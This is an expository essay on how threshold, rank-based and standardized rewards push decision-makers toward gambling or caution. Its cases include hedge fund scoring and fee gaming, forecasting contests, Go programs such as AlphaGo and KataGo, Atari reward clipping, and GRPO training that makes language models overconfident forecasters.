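The choice of $\rho$ matters even within the usual range. The last record in the table scores above the safe rate at $\rho = 2$ but below it at $\rho = 4$. Rácz cites estimates of people's actual risk aversion ranging from 0.2 to 10, so a fund that suits one investor may be a poor choice for another.

### Doubtful records among real funds

The *doubt ratio* uses this dependence on $\rho$ to look for suspicious records. It is approximately the value of $\rho$ at which a fund's score falls to zero. If $\bar{x}$ is the fund's average excess return per period and $s^2$ is the variance, then

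$$\text{doubt ratio} \approx \frac{2\bar{x}}{s^2} + 1.$$

A fund that beats the safe rate by an average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4.5% has a doubt ratio of about 6. If the standard deviation were only 0.8%, the ratio would be 157. Only an investor with an implausibly strong dislike of risk would turn down the second fund, which suggests its record may be too good to be true.

According to Rácz, a 2010 study by Brown and co-authors (not the Brown of the mid-year tournament study) introduced the ratio and applied it to 1,710 hedge funds. It found ratios above 150 for 34 funds (2%) at the 5% significance level. Other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged 27 of these funds. This agreement supports using the ratio as a warning sign but doesn't prove the managers cheated, since a fund with truly steady returns would also have a high ratio.

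Managers can report steady returns without using options by recognizing losses gradually, which is easiest with assets that rarely trade. This smoothing can raise a manipulation-proof score, although Rácz states that it cannot. Suppose the safe rate is zero and a fund gains 10% one year and loses 9.1% the next, ending where it began. At $\rho = 3$ its score is −0.9%. If the manager reports a return of zero in both years, the score rises to zero. The measure protects against manipulation through the choice of investments, but an evaluator still needs accurately reported prices.

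González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016), in *Persistent Doubt*, tested whether the choice of score changes which hedge funds look good. The top fifth of funds by Sharpe ratio kept outperforming the middle fifth throughout the sample period. When they ranked funds by a version of the manipulation-proof measure, the advantage was smaller and less lasting. Investors who chose funds by Sharpe ratio also tended to get funds with persistently suspicious doubt ratios. These results show that the two scores rank funds differently in practice, but they can't separate deliberate gaming from strategies that happen to produce small gains and rare losses.

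Rácz calculated the original measure and a simpler approximation, which uses only the mean and variance, for 32 Hungarian funds from 2010 to 2017. The two gave almost the same results, but Rácz recommends the original formula because it is more accurate.

### Losses that have not happened yet

A fund's score can reflect only the losses in its record. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates the problem with an imaginary manager, Oz, who has no skill and starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within the year. Each option sells for its expected cost of $100,000. Oz puts all the money, including the proceeds from the options, in Treasury bills yielding 4%, which is enough to cover the payouts on 111 options.

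Nine years in ten, the event does not happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. When it does happen, the option holders take nearly everything, leaving about $4.5 million. Investors' average return before fees is roughly what the bills alone would have earned. But Oz charges 2% of assets and 20% of gains above the safe rate, and these fees bring in more than $19 million on average over five years. The chance of avoiding a crash in all five years is 59%.

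After five good years, this fund would score 10.5% before fees on the manipulation-proof measure, whatever the value of $\rho$. One crash in those five years would bring the score at $\rho = 3$ below −230%. The measure is manipulation-proof only on average over all the records the fund could have produced, and an investor sees only one of them.

Foster and Young prove that the trick works in general. Suppose a skilled manager can beat the benchmark by a factor of $x_1$ in the first year, $x_2$ in the second, and so on. A manager with no skill can produce the same record with probability

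$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

by making a fair bet each year that either multiplies the fund by the required factor or wipes it out. Beating the benchmark by 5% a year for ten years requires a total factor of 1.63, so an unskilled manager can do it 61% of the time. As long as fees are never negative, the unskilled manager's expected fees are at least as high, relative to the fund's expected value, as those of a manager who delivers the same record with certainty.

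In the 2008 update of *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young add that high-water marks, delayed bonuses, penalties for poor results and making managers invest their own money are not enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can do this based on returns alone. Investors would also have to know what the manager holds.

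A very long record does carry some information about skill. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, start from the fact that a fair bet cannot raise a fund's expected value. If a fund with no skill starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, its chance of being worth 20 or more on a chosen date is at most one in twenty. An evaluator who wants 5% significance should therefore require a fund to grow twentyfold, after subtracting the safe rate and the effect of the market, which takes about 76 years at 4% a year.

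Standard tests require far less and are easy to fool. Foster and colleagues describe a hypothetical fund that holds the S&P 500 and makes a bet every six months that raises its value by 2% or, about one time in fifty, bankrupts it. Until the loss occurs, a conventional test gives a p-value below 0.00001, which would be overwhelming evidence of skill, while their own test gives 0.14. They also describe a version that gains 0.33% a month, with random variation added to make the returns look natural. If the monthly standard deviation is 2%, the fund's doubt ratio is about 17, far below the level that would arouse suspicion, and the fund has a 37% chance of lasting 25 years.

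The stricter test also makes real skill harder to recognize. For Berkshire Hathaway, famous for its investment record, the p-value was 0.00005 with the conventional test and 0.013 with the new one. Foster and colleagues then made their test more sensitive by calculating how the returns would have grown with borrowed money, which lowered the p-value to 0.00095. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* also reports that a test of this type loses little power when the evaluator demands very strong evidence. But people study Berkshire because it did so well, and the p-value has to be corrected for that selection. If Berkshire was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is no evidence of skill.

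### How one prize spoils an honest forecast

Weather forecasters faced a similar scoring problem in the 1950s, and meteorologists found a solution that works as long as nobody is competing. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probability that they actually believe. The most common one is the quadratic rule,

$$R(y,x) = 1 - (y-x)^2,$$

where $y$ is the reported probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.79 by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.9 would lower the expected score to 0.75. In general, the loss is the square of the distance between the report and the belief.

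Now suppose that two forecasters both believe the probability of rain is 0.7, and the one with the higher score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 0.71, she scores higher whenever it rains, so her chance of winning rises to 70%. The change lowers her expected score by only 0.0001. The other forecaster can respond with 0.72, and neither has a reason to stop before both report certain rain. Each then has a 50% chance again, but their expected scores have fallen from 0.79 to 0.70. The organizer also no longer learns how likely they think rain is.

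Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace the analysis of this problem to Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), who studied two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about being the best. The more they care about rank, the more reason they have to report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs. But competition does not always lead forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose three forecasters all expect a quantity to be 0.5, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If two report 0.5 and the third reports slightly less, the third wins nearly half the time instead of a third of the time.

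Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle, openly used such a strategy. Contestants predicted the results of games in a US college basketball tournament, and the top five entries won prizes. Landgraf modeled both the games and the forecasts that other competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. His example shows that at least one skilled competitor optimized for rank, but not how common the practice is or how much it reduces accuracy.

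An organizer who averages many forecasts may gain from the distortion. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

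Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are only finitely many possible winners, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With $n$ forecasters and one event, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

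$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the forecaster's score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their relative score.

A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, and she cannot change the other scores. She therefore does best to maximize her expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. In the rain example, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.7 now lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%, and claiming certainty lowers it to 45.5%. Reporting her belief is best whatever the other forecasters report. It is also best whether she likes or dislikes risk, since there is only one prize and everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it.

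With this lottery, however, the best forecaster often loses. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while the other reports 0.9. The first is more accurate but wins the lottery only 52% of the time. For a single event, this is still better than the ordinary contest, in which the less accurate forecaster would win whenever it rained. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, no other honest contest can select the better one more often, under mild technical conditions. With $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance of winning the lottery can exceed $2/n$, so the best of 100 would win at most 2% of the time.

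To improve on this, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if the forecasters believe the events are independent. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but it rises slowly. If the two forecasters in the example each repeated their predictions for 100 independent days, the better one would win about 66% of the time, rising to 90% with 1,000 days. An ordinary contest would select the better forecaster about 99% of the time after 100 days, if both reported honestly.

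### Contests between people and programs

The same incentives apply when the competitors are computer models, because their developers choose which predictions to submit. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, treat human forecasters and machine learning models alike, and note that public leaderboards for models bring money and prestige. They report that the number of events needed to find the best of $n$ forecasters grows as $n \log n$ with separate lotteries, but as $\log n$ in an ordinary contest with honest reports. A later design also needs only about $\log n$ events, but it makes forecasters only approximately honest. As far as they know, no major contest has used the lotteries or the later design, partly because organizers don't want chance to decide the winner.

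WOMAC keeps chance out of the selection by comparing each forecast with an estimate built from the other competitors' predictions, instead of with the outcome. The estimate gives more weight to competitors who were accurate on other events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor quadratic score against the outcome, although the forecast was only one percentage point off. If WOMAC's estimate is 4%, the same forecaster scores very well.

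On data from real forecasting contests, WOMAC predicted competitors' scores and ranks on new questions better than the ordinary method did. The evidence that it makes competitors honest is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a forecaster does best by being honest when rivals are honest and the organizer scores everyone against the true probabilities. No organizer knows those probabilities, and the proof does not cover the estimates that WOMAC uses in their place. WOMAC might reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, which would encourage herding instead of gambling.

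## Go programs that maximize the chance of winning

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every spot they occupy or surround, and the surrounded spots are their *territory*. White gets a bonus for moving second, the *komi*, typically 7.5 points. The player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

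AlphaGo, the program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned partly by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end. AlphaGo also had a *value network*, trained to predict this final reward from a position. The margin in points affected neither the reward nor what the network was trained to predict. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, also learned from wins and losses alone, as did open-source programs that copied its method.

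### Points given up for safety or for a chance

This is a threshold reward with the bar at a bare win. The following invented examples show what it favors. In each position, the program chooses between two moves:

| Move | Chance of winning | Average reward | Average margin in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead, safe: wins by 1 or loses by 10 | 99% | 0.98 | +0.9 |
| Ahead, ambitious: wins by 20 or loses by 10 | 97% | 0.94 | +19.1 |
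| Behind, solid: wins by 1 or loses by 5 | 2% | −0.96 | −4.9 |
| Behind, bold: wins by 1 or loses by 25 | 5% | −0.90 | −23.7 |

When ahead, the program gives up about 18 points on average to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. When behind, it gives up about 19 points to raise that chance by three percentage points, much as a losing hockey team pulls its goalkeeper.

AlphaGo protected its leads this way in its match in Seoul. Chouard, who covered the match for *Nature*, wrote that it sometimes played moves that lost material because it was maximizing its chance of winning, whereas human players tend to maximize territory. In the second game, commentators took move 167 for a blunder, but AlphaGo won. The professional An Younggil suggested treating such slack moves as a declaration of victory. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point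 in the first game of their match, but that narrow margin is little evidence that the game was close.

A program may give away points because its search missed something or because the move makes the rest of the game more predictable (Irpan, 2016). A third possible explanation is that the points no longer affect the result. When every reasonable move is certain to win, a program rewarded only for winning gets the same reward for any margin, so it can lose points without making the win any safer. Michael Redmond, a professional who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often found that the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to 0.5 near the end.

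### Differences too small for the search to find

AlphaGo chose its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many continuations and averages the results for each candidate move. It evaluated positions reached in the search by combining the value network's prediction with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. These averages contain random error, which matters most when one player is far ahead.

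A simpler search might only simulate games, running 1,000 after each of two moves. One move might be worth two points more than the other, and the final margins might have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Average lead after the weaker move | Chance of winning, weaker → better move | Difference, in percentage points | Typical error in the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50.0% → 55.3% | 5.3 | 2.2 |
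| 30 points | 97.7% → 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 45 points | 99.87% → 99.91% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In an even game, the search nearly always finds the better move. With a lead of 45 points, the error in the estimated chance of winning is three times the difference between the moves, so the choice is close to random. The same happens when the program is far behind.

More simulations reduce the error but don't remove it. SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, as saying that repeating a search of 10 million simulations might produce a different move of similar value. Training also does little to improve the value network's estimates near certainty, because misjudging a chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point raises the network's average squared error by only 0.000004. By comparison, Silver and colleagues report an error of 0.234 on positions the network had not seen.

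A losing program has a further problem, because the search averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose a move wins against 19 of the 20 possible replies and loses to the other. A search that has tried each reply equally often will estimate a 95% chance of winning, although a good opponent will find the reply that refutes the move. A longer search concentrates on that reply, and the estimate falls toward zero. But if the search stops too early or overlooks the reply, the move can look better than any solid alternative. This can happen without any assumption of human error, since AlphaGo's value network estimated results against a copy of itself.

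### AlphaGo's lost fourth game

AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of its fourth game against Lee, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee then played an unexpected stone in the center at move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said in tweets reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and did not drop sharply until move 87.

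AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves and resigned after move 180. The commentator David Ormerod described moves 87 to 101 as mistakes typical of Monte Carlo programs. The usual explanation is that no solid move offered much chance of winning, so the program chose moves that would work only if Lee answered badly.

That can't explain the mistake at move 79, when AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at above 50%. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond concluded Lee's move 78 did not work. AlphaGo had a good reply but missed it. Ormerod suspected that the search had discarded an important line of play too early.

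Random error when the estimated chance of winning is near zero is also a doubtful explanation for the later moves. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimate fell below 20%, but it played on for nearly 80 moves after move 101. If the rule applied throughout, the estimate was still above 20% during its worst play. In the simple search above, two extra points would raise a 20% chance by about four percentage points, twice the typical error. Overlooked replies therefore seem a more likely cause than random error. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day, and one game is not enough to tell whether a program rewarded for points would have done better.

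### Moving the bar during the search

Programmers met this problem well before AlphaGo, especially in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. Baudiš (2011) observes that a large handicap can be a disadvantage for a program facing a strong human, because its search plays badly from extreme positions, which he attributes to a low signal-to-noise ratio.

His remedy, *dynamic komi*, adds or subtracts points from the final score of each simulated game before the search records who won. If the program is 30 points ahead, for example, the search can count only games won by more than 30 points as wins. In the table of search errors, this moves the program from the second row to the first, where two extra points are easy to detect.

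The adjustment also changes the goal. A program that must win by 30 points may risk a game it has already won, and one that is 30 points behind will count a loss by 29 as a success. So the adjustment has to shrink as the game nears its end, or the losing program will never try to win. Baudiš compared several versions and measured their effect on playing strength. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly list dynamic komi as one of the three notable original improvements in their program, Pachi.

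Pachi also gave the score a small weight, an idea from an earlier program called Fuego. On a scale from 0 to 1, the narrowest win was worth 0.96, and each point of margin added 0.001, up to 1 for a win by 40 points or more. With these values, the safe and ambitious moves in the first table are almost tied, at 0.9517 and 0.9515.

### A curve instead of a single chance

Another approach is to have the network predict how the chance of winning would change with the komi. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes each position by an S-shaped curve with two parameters. In one common form, the chance of winning after giving the opponent $k$ extra points is

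$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-k)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the lead in points and $\beta$ measures how certain that lead is. A one-point lead with $\beta = 4.6$ gives a 99% chance of winning, and a 20-point lead with $\beta = 0.174$ gives 97%. If the opponent received ten extra points, the first chance would fall to almost zero and the second to 85%.

A program can use the whole curve by averaging the chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. For handicaps from zero to ten points, the average is 10% for the narrow lead and 92% for the large one. SAI can be set to aim for larger margins while still prioritizing winning.

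Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI* (2019), tested a version of SAI for the small 9 by 9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength. SAI won the first three games as White, giving up zero, two and four points of komi. It lost the fourth with a six-point disadvantage, then won the fifth as Black with the same disadvantage. Five games are too few to measure SAI's strength precisely. They tested whether it could win from behind, but didn't test whether it won by more than an ordinary program would.

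### KataGo's reward for points

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, an open-source program whose search values both winning and the score. If $x$ is the final margin, the version in the paper's 2020 revision maximizes the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ sets the importance of the score. Wu started training with $c = 0.5$ and reduced it to 0.4 after two days. Before each search, the program sets $x_0$ to the margin its network currently predicts. The network also predicts how uncertain the margin is, and the search uses both predictions to calculate the average of the second term.

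On a full-sized board with $c = 0.4$, an extra point near the predicted margin is worth up to 0.67 percentage points of winning chance, while one 40 points away is worth only 0.12. The curve flattens so that unlikely large gains and losses don't influence the program's play too much. Resetting $x_0$ keeps the steep part of the curve near the current predicted margin. Without resetting, a program 60 points ahead would gain about an eleventh as much from an extra point.

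If KataGo expected to win by ten points, the safe move in the first table would be worth 0.87 and the ambitious one 1.05. KataGo would choose the ambitious move even if that move's chance of winning were only 90%. The score term therefore not only breaks ties but can also lead the program to give up some wins in exchange for points.

None of Wu's experiments removed the score term alone, so they do not show how often this happens or how it affects KataGo's style. One shorter training run removed the network's predictions of the score and of who would own each part of the board. The resulting program was 190 rating points weaker, enough to lose about three games in four against the full version. Training without these predictions would have taken about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

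That result concerns what the network learns to predict. A single win or loss gives little information about which part of the board decided the game, whereas a wrong prediction about one corner shows where the network's error was. A programmer could keep this benefit and still have the program maximize only its chance of winning. However, Wu suggests that valuing the score helps training in another way, because it gives the program something to learn from positions in which the winner is already clear.

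### Whether the reward was wrong

In a tournament, only the result counts and a smaller margin harms nobody, so a program is right to give up 18 points to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. On this view, AlphaGo's narrow wins were not a problem, and its loss to Lee is a reason to improve its search rather than change its reward.

This argument assumes that the estimated chance of winning is accurate. A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a discussion on a Go forum, argued that extra points can protect a program against its own misjudgments. They proposed choosing the move with the larger margin whenever the chances of winning were almost the same, for example within 0.01 percentage points. If a program wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, it might still win with a 20-point lead but not with a one-point lead. However, 0.01 percentage points is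 much smaller than the random error in the simple search above, so the rule would often fail to recognize that two moves are equally likely to win.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap. A student who asks which of two endgame moves is worth more learns little from a program that is rewarded only for winning and gives both moves a 99.9% chance. A program that gives a weaker player a handicap of extra stones starts far behind, and it needs to gain ground patiently instead of setting traps that a careful opponent would see.

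## Learning agents with clipped, thresholded or standardized rewards

A Go program's reward has a step between losing and winning because the rules of Go do. In other tasks, programmers reshape the reward for convenience, often to keep training stable, without thinking about risk. A reinforcement learner maximizes its expected reward, so any nonlinearity they introduce can still lead it to seek or avoid variability in outcomes.

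### Atari scores cut to plus or minus one

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned seven Atari video games with the same settings. Scores differ greatly from game to game, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high for another. During training, the researchers therefore replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1. Programmers call this *reward clipping*, although the usual version leaves rewards between −1 and +1 unchanged.

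Clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 removes information about the size of rare disasters. Suppose an action earns +1 with 90% probability and −100 otherwise. Its expected reward is −9.1, but after clipping the loss counts as −1 and the expected reward is 0.8, so the agent would choose this action over doing nothing. Clipping also removes information about the size of rare successes. An action that earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise is worth 10 on average, but only 0.1 after clipping, so the agent would prefer a certain reward of 1.

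van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, compared trained agents with and without clipping. In place of clipping they used a method called Pop-Art, which shifts and rescales the values that the network learns to predict. The shift and scale are the same for every action, so they don't change which action has the highest expected value.

In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping gives the agent +1 for eating either a pellet or a ghost, although a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts, while the unclipped agent hunted them and scored more. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This strategy, which van Hasselt and colleagues describe as safer, scored more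 in the long run. They suggest the unclipped agent did worse partly because it gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

Across 57 games, the unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32, and the median difference was 0.4%. Clipping changed the agents' behavior but didn't make them much worse at a typical game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, regardless of size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of risk, since a ghost is worth more than a pellet even when both rewards are certain. Clipping's effect on rare disasters follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments didn't test it.

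Many later Atari agents learned from unclipped scores but compressed the predicted totals, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Compression shrinks large values more than small ones, so it can make an agent cautious, as a concave reward does. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that clipping makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 identical to an agent, and argues that researchers should state such choices explicitly.

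### A bar on the total score

Suppose an agent plays two rounds, and in each it can take a guaranteed 1 point or a 30% chance of 3 points. Two safe choices total 2 points, while two gambles average 1.8. If the programmer rewards only totals of at least 3, two safe choices never earn the reward, and one safe choice and one gamble earn it 30% of the time. Two gambles reach 3 unless both fail, so they earn it 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the time. The agent does best by gambling twice, even though this lowers its expected total by 0.2 points.

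The best plan here is the same whatever happens in the first round. Usually, though, an agent has to know its running score to act like a contestant who is behind. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 2 points or 0 in the first round, and the agent chooses only in the second. The safe choice is certain to reach the bar if the agent has 2 points, but only the gamble can reach it if the agent has none. An agent that sees its score succeeds 65% of the time. An agent that doesn't see its score has to make the same choice in both situations, so it does best by playing safe, which succeeds 50% of the time.

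McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked this out for a simplified game of robot soccer. In each of 120 time steps, a team picks one of three plays:

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team maximizes its average goal difference by always choosing the balanced play. It then wins 44.2% of games, loses 44.2% and ties the rest. But a team one goal behind with one step left ties 25% of the time with the offensive play and only 5% with the balanced one. The best policy for winning is to attack when behind late in the game and defend when ahead. This policy wins about 50% of games and loses 35%, but its average goal difference is lower.

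McMillen and Veloso found this policy by adding the score difference and the time left to the description of each situation, then working backward from the end of the game. The robots did not learn it by trial and error. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the broader use of a running total for risk-sensitive goals to 2011 work by Bäuerle and Ott. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), an agent deliberately trained to seek risk adapted to the rewards it had already received because it could see their total.

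*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) uses the same idea to make agents more reliable. The agent tracks how much reward it still needs, which lets ordinary learning methods maximize its chance of getting it. The main example is a driver who wants to arrive on time. Like any threshold, the deadline favors caution only if it is easy enough to meet. A driver who is too late to make it by a steady route does best to take a less reliable one that is sometimes faster, even if it is slower on average.

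### A bar that rises with the agent's own results

An agent learns little from a fixed threshold that it always passes or always fails. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) set the threshold from the agent's own recent scores. Their agent packed items into the smallest bin it could, and a perfect packing scored 1. After each attempt, it received +1 if its score beat a percentile of the last 250 scores and −1 if it fell short, with ties settled at random.

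On problems with ten items, Laterre and colleagues tried reward thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. With all three, the agent learned faster, scored higher on average and found perfect packings more often than when it was trained on the score itself. The 75th percentile worked best during training, but the 50th gave the best final results on problems with 20 to 50 items. They suggest that ranking helps because a perfect packing scores 1 and the next best scores 0.96. Ranking can turn that small difference into the difference between +1 and −1.

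The one-half rule for contests suggests that a threshold above the median could encourage gambling in a task where results depend more on chance. Suppose results are normally distributed and the agent must beat the 75th percentile of its past results. If it doubled its standard deviation but lowered its average by half the original standard deviation, its chance of success would rise from 25% to 28%. As the new results replaced the old ones, the threshold would rise until the agent again succeeded 25% of the time. If it then returned to its earlier way of playing, it would succeed only 20% of the time, so it could stay with the lower average.

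Laterre and colleagues did not test for risk-seeking, and their task leaves little room for gambling because the agent sees all the items before it starts and the same placements always give the same score. They do mention another drawback, that an agent can receive a reward of −1 for a good packing if the problem was unusually hard.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Many language models learn by comparing several responses to the same prompt. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, gives each response an *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the group has $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

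$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the learner risk-neutral if each response's reward depends only on that response. The other responses' rewards are then independent of this one, so subtracting them removes only a constant on average. Because each response also contributes to the mean, every expected advantage shrinks by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, which changes the size of the training step but not its direction.

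Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction, because the divisor depends on which outcomes occurred. Suppose a group has eight samples. Four take a safe action that always earns 0, and four take a risky action that earns +1 with a probability of 90% and −20 otherwise. The risky action loses 1.1 on average. Its advantage, averaged over the four risky samples, depends on how many of them suffer the loss:

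| Losses among the four risky samples | Probability | Advantage before division | After division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| One | 29.2% | −2.13 | −0.31 |
| Two | 4.9% | −4.75 | −0.54 |
| Three or four | 0.4% | −7.45 | −0.76 |
| Average over all groups | | −0.55 | +0.54 |

In a group with no losses, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the risky action's small gain. A single loss raises the standard deviation to 6.8, so dividing by it removes most of the penalty. Because of this division, training makes the risky action more likely rather than less likely.

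The distortion depends on the size of the group. If half the samples always take the risky action, its average advantage after division is:

| Group size | Average advantage of the risky action |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.80 |
| 8 | +0.54 |
| 16 | +0.30 |
| 32 | +0.07 |
| 64 | −0.07 |

*SocialRL* (2026) finds that, for independent samples, this kind of bias is roughly inversely proportional to the group size. In a very large group, the standard deviation hardly varies, so dividing by it only rescales the training step. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A pair then works like the pairwise contests that Dekel and Scotchmer studied, in which the action that wins more often becomes more common, no matter how badly it sometimes loses.

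If every reward is 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation cannot hide a large loss. It mainly changes how much each prompt counts. The formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) implies that, in large groups, an improvement on a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time counts about five times as much as an equal improvement at 50%. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drop the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents Dr. GRPO as a fix for this uneven weighting, not for risk-taking. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also doesn't divide, but subtracts the average reward of the other responses.

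Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can help or hurt in practice. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested it on language models that recommend items, with rewards that could be fractions. If a group's only success earns a tiny reward, the standard deviation is very small, so division can greatly magnify that success. Training broke down in one run with a Llama model after about 850 steps. A Qwen model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its lists, and division improved its results.

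### Overconfident forecasts in trained models

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, the most direct test of division and risk, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of partly random events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so it favors honest forecasts.

Their first experiment used a minimal model that chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each of 20 categories of question. The second trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether altering a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The table shows the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened:

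| Training method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO, which learns its own baseline | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the first experiment, GRPO trained the model to give a probability of 99% to events that were more likely than not and 1% to the rest. Removing the division by the standard deviation almost eliminated this error. All the methods predicted the more likely outcome about equally well, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

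Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 80%. If the event happens, the bolder responses score higher by 0.13. If it doesn't, they score lower by 0.41, so the honest responses have the higher average. But standardizing the scores within this evenly split group turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The bolder responses get +1 with a probability of 70% and −1 otherwise, an average of +0.4. Once 80% has become the usual answer, 90% has the same average advantage over it. Two forecasters competing for a single prize push each other toward extreme forecasts for much the same reason.

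An extreme forecast usually gains a little reward and sometimes loses a lot. For an event with a true probability of 70%, reporting 99% earns an average reward of −1.39, compared with −0.61 for reporting 70%. The models trained with GRPO therefore got more variable rewards and a lower expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec also ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes it unusually clear that the division was the cause. However, they tested only one language model, on one kind of real task.

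Larger groups would not fix this problem. The result in *SocialRL* assumes independent samples, but every response in a group is scored against the same realized outcome. At any group size, the scores are more spread out when a likely event fails to happen, so dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

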